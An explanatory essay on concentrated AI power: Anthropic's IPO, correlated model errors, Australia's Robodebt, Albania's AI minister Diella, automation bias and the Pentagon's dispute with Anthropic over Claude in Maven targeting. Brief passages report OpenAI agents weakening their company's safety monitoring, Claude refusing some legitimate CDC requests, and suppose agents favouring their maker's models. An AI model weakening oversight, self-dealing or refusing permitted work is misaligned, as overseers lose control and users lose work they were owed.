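Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest IPO on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares sold were about 5% of the company. Before the IPO, The Information reported that Anthropic was seeking special voting control for its seven co-founders. This could let seven people control a company in which millions of savers hold shares.

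The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Akimitsu cites, argues that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which can then protect its market power. The most direct way to seek political power is to spend money. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, modest sums for companies of their size. Election spending is much larger. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

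Anthropic raised about 4,000 times the amount of that donation when it went public, so it could spend far more if it chose to. For now, the AI companies and their investors are partly spending against each other, which limits how much political influence any of them can buy. Political ties can also hurt a company. Kharazian writes that investors marked down SpaceXAI after the Democrats' victories in November 2026 because of Musk's relationship with the Trump administration.

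Debt may give the industry more influence than donations do. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a laboratory that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents about Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026, with figures ranging from about $20 billion to "up to $100 billion".

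If pension funds and banks hold a lot of this debt, ministers will have a reason to protect AI companies from failure, and perhaps from costly rules, even if nobody lobbies them. Large banks had similar influence in 2008. But a government that rescues a company can set terms or take a stake in it, so a crash could leave the industry with less political power.

### Many firms, one mistake

When many organisations use one model, they can all make the same mistake at once. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index roughly measures this exposure. Divided by 10,000, it is the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of spending went to the same supplier. On Menlo's figures, that chance rose from 28% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

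Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to flag dangerous drug combinations, and each system misses 1% of them. If the systems' errors are independent, on average one hospital misses any given combination, and the others can warn it. If all the hospitals use the same model, the average error rate is still 1%, but they all miss the same combinations, so none can warn the others. A Delaware insurer covering many companies with the same AI manager would face this problem.

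In July 2024, a faulty update from a single supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines around the world cancelled flights. That failure was obvious within minutes, but a subtler error in a widely used AI model could go unnoticed. If the model slightly underestimated the risk of a certain kind of loan, it could mislead many banks for years.

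Buying AI from two suppliers protects against errors less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, far more often than by chance. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

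Open-weight models do not solve the problem either. According to 岳, Kimi receives 61% of US companies' spending on open-weight models, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. The concentration index for these shares is 4,125, slightly higher than for the market as a whole. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has little power over a company that runs the model on its own computers, since it cannot cut the company off or raise the price, but every copy of the same version has the same flaws.

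### Owners or AI

Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to achieve them. The supplier is the entity that gains power from a large market share, and the model is its system. Even if the model has no goals of its own, the supplier can raise prices, refuse customers or change how the model behaves. For instance, it could make the model slightly more favourable to the supplier's side when a minister's aide asks about AI regulation, and one update would reach thousands of offices overnight.

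AI itself would gain power if a widely used model pursued an aim that nobody had chosen and its developer could not detect or correct this. Concentration would make this much worse, because copies of the model would pursue the same aim in thousands of organisations and might act alike without communicating. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well a few laboratories supervise their own models. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases, although the company found out and could respond.

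Concentration also makes a bad model easier to correct. If one company runs the model for everybody, it can repair or withdraw the model everywhere at once, and regulators know which company to contact. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the thousands of computers that hold a copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would be a good defence against control by a small group of owners, but it could make a faulty model harder to withdraw.

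People still choose their AI suppliers and have repeatedly switched between them, but agents may make more of these choices as they do more of the work. Menlo reports that agents already account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If companies let agents choose the model for each task, a model could favour itself or its maker's other products, and its market share would no longer depend only on what people think of it.

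## Governments that let software decide: Robodebt and Albania's AI minister

People who claim benefits can't switch governments the way a company can usually switch AI suppliers. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used a simple automated rule to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis, in a scheme Australians nicknamed Robodebt. By contrast, Albania's prime minister made an AI system a minister in September 2025, but it has decided very little since.

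### A$1,000 a fortnight

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly showed earnings over much longer periods. In 2015 the Department of Human Services proposed using those records to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The former judge Catherine Holmes led this public inquiry. If someone's tax records and benefit claims did not match and nobody could explain why, the department spread the income in the tax records evenly across the fortnights they covered, a method called income averaging.

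Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the rest of the year. She claims benefits for the 13 fortnights without work and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the department treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each. For simplicity, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On A$1,000 of income she would be entitled to only A$50. The department would claim back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

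A man who claimed for the same 13 fortnights while secretly earning a steady A$1,000 a fortnight all year would get the same demand, but he would actually owe the money. The two cases can't be told apart from an annual total. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He told ANU Reporter that when he noticed the problem in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

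Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask an employer for payslips. The online system that followed the pilot removed most of that work, and the department went from handling about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If a proper investigation takes two hours, 20,000 cases a week would require more than 1,000 full-time investigators.

The work passed to the people who received the letters. They had to disprove the debt or pay it, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Some had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had warned them to keep the evidence, according to passages of the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. A former waiter whose restaurant had closed might have no way to get a payslip.

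*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

### Four years of warnings

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal went to cabinet without that warning. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. In 2018 the Ombudsman questioned whether the method was legal and was "fobbed off", in the Royal Commission's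 words.

The tribunals could cancel only the individual debt under review. The department did not appeal, so the question of whether the whole scheme was lawful did not reach the higher courts. When legal aid lawyers took Madeleine Masterton's case to the Federal Court, the department dropped her debt, which left the judge with little to decide. A government can keep an unlawful system running at little expense by conceding one case at a time, because few people sue over a few thousand dollars.

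The lawyers' next client was Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone and conceded her case. With both sides' consent, the judge ordered that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, according to Senate committee text on the blog barnoldlaw (2022). A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund what people had paid and cancel the remaining debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

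The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and made 57 recommendations. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Establishing individual responsibility took even longer than stopping the scheme. NACC (2026), the national anti-corruption commission's report on six people the inquiry had referred to it, appeared more than six years after the averaging stopped.

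Robodebt used a calculation that anyone could do by hand, not modern AI, and the software had no aims of its own. The government introduced it as a budget measure to save money. Ministers could have ended it at any time in those four years, so the software did not control the Australian government by the standard of decisive influence.

The Robodebt software did acquire authority that nobody had properly examined. Australian law already allowed the head of the department to let a computer program make decisions, which then counted as the head's own. Once the program had produced a debt, the call-centre worker, the debt collector and the minister could each assume that another part of the system had established the figures they saw. The person who received the debt letter had the best evidence that the figure was wrong but the least power to change it.

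A language model would probably not make this mistake, since it could read payslips and ask about gaps in employment. But Whiteford could expose the flaw in averaging with arithmetic any journalist could follow. If a model with billions of parameters had wrongly assessed the same people, critics might have needed much longer than four years to show why.

### Albania's minister for AI

Diella (from the Albanian word for sun) began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". It appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional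 dress and told members that it was "constitutional". Fortune (2025) reported that opposition members banged on their tables, the session ended after 25 minutes, and the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

Diella's legal position is much weaker than its title. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella. An earlier decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office described this as a specific function of the prime minister. Legally, then, Diella is a system that Rama runs. It cannot vote in cabinet, and if it ever chose a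 winning bid, he would presumably have to answer for it.

Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, is suing the government. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha says she agreed only to appear as the website's assistant for a year. The government rejects her claim.

A criminal inquiry has done more damage to the project. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have examined 19 procurements worth up to about €59 million, Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. AKSHI's former director spent time under house arrest, but by early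 November a court had lifted it, instead requiring her to report to the police twice a month and barring her from leaving the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Prosecutors say the group chose the winners in advance and used threats to make competitors withdraw their complaints. In one case it allegedly held a businessman captive. If the allegations are true, an honest judge of bids could do little alone to prevent this kind of corruption. An AI system that scored the remaining bids fairly could still pick the company the group had chosen.

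Someone also has to decide what counts as a good bid. In the example below, the cheapest bid gets 100 marks for price, and more expensive bids get proportionately fewer.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.0 million | €1.2 million |
| Marks for quality | 60 | 90 |
| Total if price counts for 70% | 88 | 85 |
| Total if price counts for 50% | 80 | 87 |

Company A wins under the first rule and company B under the second, and the software applies both rules correctly. An official who knows roughly what each company will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weights. This would be harder if the government published a scoring rule, fixed it before anyone bid, and used it for every tender of the same kind, but a government can do that without AI.

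Diella has apparently not decided a single tender. In February Shehu found that it was still a chatbot and that nobody had produced public evidence of it making decisions autonomously. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that on 17 November 2026 Rama announced that the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. Diella would gather a company's documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. But Rama said that it was still "being prepared" for this work, and according to the government's summary of the plan, people will still make the decisions. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement next autumn, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

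In the same speech, Rama said procurement had already improved. Procedures without competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. The improvement began a decade before Diella existed, so it can't be the result of Diella. The figures also count procedures regardless of their value, so a few large contracts awarded without competition would barely affect them, and a tender with three bidders counts as competitive even if two of them have been threatened.

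### How often officials overrule software

Albania's promise to keep decisions human matters more if officials will overrule Diella when it is wrong. Automation bias could make that rare. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. That suggests rubber-stamping, though the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software was wrong. Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers control the advice and so know when it is wrong.

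Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments in 2023, all from the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction about a teacher, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third tested civil servants, who may have been unusually wary because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

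This is good evidence that officials are not especially in awe of computers. It is weaker evidence that they check computers' output, because someone who defers to every expert and every algorithm would show no difference between the two. Friso Selten and two co-authors found that 124 Dutch police officers were more likely to trust and follow AI recommendations that matched their own judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these would catch the software's errors only when those errors contradicted their own judgement.

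Studies of real decisions are also mixed. In a trial covering nearly 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail, and the score had little effect on the decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline used a tool that rated the risk to a child from 1 to 20. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and two co-authors found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This was not a designed experiment, but the staff were doing their normal jobs and did not know about the fault.

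Results from other professions are less encouraging. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in recruitment and banking and found them just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

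Much of the difference is probably due to what the reviewers could see. The hotline staff had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own reasons to doubt a score. The radiologists had the whole image, but a wrong suggestion could change how they interpreted it. A clerk who opened a Robodebt file and saw only an annual income, an average and a debt would have found nothing suspicious, because the average had been calculated correctly.

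### The SCHUFA judgment

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole, since an organisation could have software make the decision and pay someone to sign it.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score to her, because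 SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score worked.

Automated decisions are still lawful in three cases: a contract requires them, the person gives explicit consent, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side of the story and contest the result. In February 2025 the court added that companies must explain clearly how they used someone's data, and that a formula alone is not enough. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month.

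The same reasoning plausibly applies to a benefits office that relies heavily on a risk score. But the court did not specify how strong the reliance must be, and a claimant would need the office's internal figures to prove that reliance. A government can also use the third exception by passing a law that authorises the system. If parliament had passed such a law and also changed the definition of income, Robodebt might have been legal, and the woman in the example would still have received a demand for A$5,850.

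A human signature offers little protection if the reviewer is allowed to check only whether the software applied the rule. An official who averaged the woman's income by hand would have calculated the same wrong debt. A signature also does little if the reviewer has no evidence except the software's summary, or has to justify every disagreement in writing but can agree with a click. Managers can unintentionally make this worse by measuring how many cases each reviewer closes. The problem is worst when reviewers have the least time, as with AI that proposes military targets.

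Courts can examine whether the person who signed off on a software decision really reviewed it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the review not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or that they had spoken to the drivers. A ministry could apply the same tests to its own reviews. It could also put known errors into the reviewers' files and count how many they catch, much as airports test their baggage screeners with fake weapons.

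### Laws drafted by AI

Drafting a benefits law affects more people than reviewing a single claim, because the law applies to everyone who claims. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and only afterwards did he reveal that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors could read the whole bill in a few minutes, so they could still have rejected it. It would be much harder for them to check a 300-page tax bill in which the model had made a hundred small choices that nobody had asked for.

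Civil servants already use AI for parts of their work. The British government uses a tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to consultations into themes. It was first used in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures in Scotland, and people checked the results. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer wanted to produce "good enough" rules quickly.

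An author who quickly supplies the first draft of a rule gains influence even if every official is free to rewrite it. An official who writes a rule from scratch must find a reason for each clause, but one who receives a finished draft must find a reason to change a clause, and each objection delays a document that otherwise looks ready. Human lobbyists have long offered legislators model bills for this reason.

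The larger plans are still mostly announcements. Albania's prime minister said in October 2025 that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. The United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member without a vote. Kazakhstan's state investment fund announced an AI board member with a vote. That vote alone could only break a tie, but a director who disagreed with the AI would have to explain why to colleagues who had read the same analysis.

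The most ambitious plan for legislation also comes from the Emirates, which in April 2025 approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and predicted that AI would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The office is meant to connect the country's laws with court judgments and data from public services, so that AI can track the effects of each law and regularly suggest amendments. Ministers would still approve the changes, but the system that proposed an amendment would also measure whether it had worked. Unless ministers paid for a separate evaluation, they would have no other evidence for refusing the next amendment.

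## The US military's dependence on AI suppliers

Like Albania's government, the US military gets its most capable AI from private companies. On 27 February 2026 the US government banned one of them, Anthropic, after a dispute over how the military could use its Claude models. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces chose targets with software that used Claude.

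### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the project's main product as a single map that combines many sources of intelligence. In 2024 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version.

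Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target. In a single program, Maven, an officer can select a box, compare the distance, fuel and time for each force that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000.

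Language models, which came later, let an analyst ask questions in plain English. They can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. An anonymous intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

Maven runs on classified networks, and Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to put its models on them. Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Claude was the language model in Maven largely because no rival had yet completed the slow process of getting onto those networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, later admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

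### A thousand targets and a school

In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. The system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, ranked them by importance, recommended weapons, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike, according to *Washington Post* and *Guardian* reports relayed by The Decoder. By early April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

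Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, RTÉ reported. He also said AI could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but neither specifies how long anyone spends on a target. If 20 people each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they could spend an average of about 14 person-minutes on each. A team of 2,000 could spend 24 person-hours per target. The real staff may have been much larger than 20, and planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance.

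One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab. The Arms Control Association says it killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children died. *The New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

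Accounts of the cause differ. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude.

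The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Officials have published the number of targets and described Maven's role in general terms, but in April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well the system had performed. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a program put the school on the target list, or what the officer who approved the strike saw.

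Outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI could both be to blame. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the entry correctly and still recommended the school as a target. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found nothing wrong, much like a clerk checking a Robodebt file. People can make this mistake without AI. In 1999, American planners relying on outdated maps and databases bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

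But faster strikes make bad records more dangerous. Suppose one entry in 500 on a target list is out of date in a way that would lead to a strike that kills civilians. At 100 strikes a day, such a strike would happen about once every five days, and commanders would have some time after the first one to recheck the list. At 1,000 strikes a day, they should expect two on the first day.

### "All lawful uses"

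The dispute with Anthropic began months before the war. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history in detail. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

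Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

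Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

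Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which different courts had to review. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March.

| | Procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: request to pause it refused |
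| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her view, the law on supply chain risks concerned adversaries who might sabotage a system, not a supplier that openly argued about its contract.

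The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court denied Anthropic's petitions in its September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

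The second designation therefore still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems, including those its contractors supply. Michael likewise said after Lin's August ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

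### Six months to replace a model

The dispute shows roughly how much the Pentagon depended on Claude. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security, but in the same post he ordered it to keep serving the military for up to six months. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The military still used Claude for targeting after the ban, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*.

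Hegseth was apparently unwilling to switch Claude off at once, on the eve of a war, but willing to replace it by September. So the Pentagon depended on Claude in the short term, but this falls well short of decisive influence. In its hotel case, the European Commission found that three years was too short for control, and Hegseth expected to have replaced Anthropic in six months.

The six months were a deadline, however, not a measure of how long replacing the model would take. Michael said that putting another model on classified systems took "a lot of work" and that he could not simply turn on a few others. Palantir describes its software as compatible with many models, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March only that it would "probably" work with others in the future. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. CSIS found it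 unclear which of their models, if any, would run in Maven.

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic's rivals presumably accepted the terms it had refused. The concentration of the model market matters to armies as well as businesses. With several suppliers available, the Pentagon lost some months of work when one company refused. If Anthropic had been the only company able to supply a good enough model, Hegseth would have had to accept its terms, compel it to supply the model or go without.

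Neither side gave way on the two remaining restrictions. But in April Anthropic began offering government partners its next model, Mythos, which it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had started to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a risk only weeks before. A ban seems much easier to maintain when the government can buy a similar model from a rival.

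The dispute with Anthropic tested only the Pentagon's dependence on the language model, and the Pentagon might find Palantir harder to replace. CSIS estimates that Palantir's Maven has about 80,000 users, based on the company's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a permanent budget programme, and the department has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform for 2027. Replacing Palantir would mean reconnecting the data feeds and retraining tens of thousands of people, whereas a new language model could work with the same interface.

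### Two readings of the dispute

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It said a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

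The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions. An officer facing a missile attack would not have time for that call. But the restrictions existed only in the contract. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, or see how the military used it. Ignoring the restrictions might lead to a lawsuit, but it would not stop Claude from running.

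The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version of Claude. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which should catch some problems, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining objection.

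A supplier can still influence an operation through the way it trains a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The appeals court was right to worry that an overly constrained model could fail in the middle of an operation. But a model from OpenAI or Google could fail in the same way, so banning Anthropic does little to reduce that risk.

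Anthropic's supporters see the dispute as an abuse of government power. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had told the judges that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

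Hegseth's order to contractors would probably have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Google and Amazon, its main sources of computing power, both do business with the military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Without their data centres, Anthropic could hardly have served any of its customers. Lin found that no law authorised such a boycott.

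The government had more power over Anthropic than Anthropic had over it. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract and make the Pentagon spend months replacing Claude, but Hegseth's order could have put Anthropic out of business if the courts had let it stand. A supplier's right to refuse, which some may see as a useful safeguard against officials using AI to seize power, offered little protection here because a competitor signed a deal the same day.

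### A promise and a request

Later in 2026 the government relied on softer methods. In September, AI companies gave the White House a "morally binding" commitment, which, unlike a contract, officials cannot enforce in court. If a company broke its word, officials could embarrass it or buy from its competitors, and after the government's treatment of Anthropic, a company might reasonably fear worse.

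In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Cryptography protects military communications as well as bank payments, so an intelligence agency has reason to want such findings kept secret, to protect its own side's messages and perhaps to read other people's.

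The companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They may have agreed to more in private. Judging by what is public, the NSA got some of the secrecy it wanted but not the halt in research.

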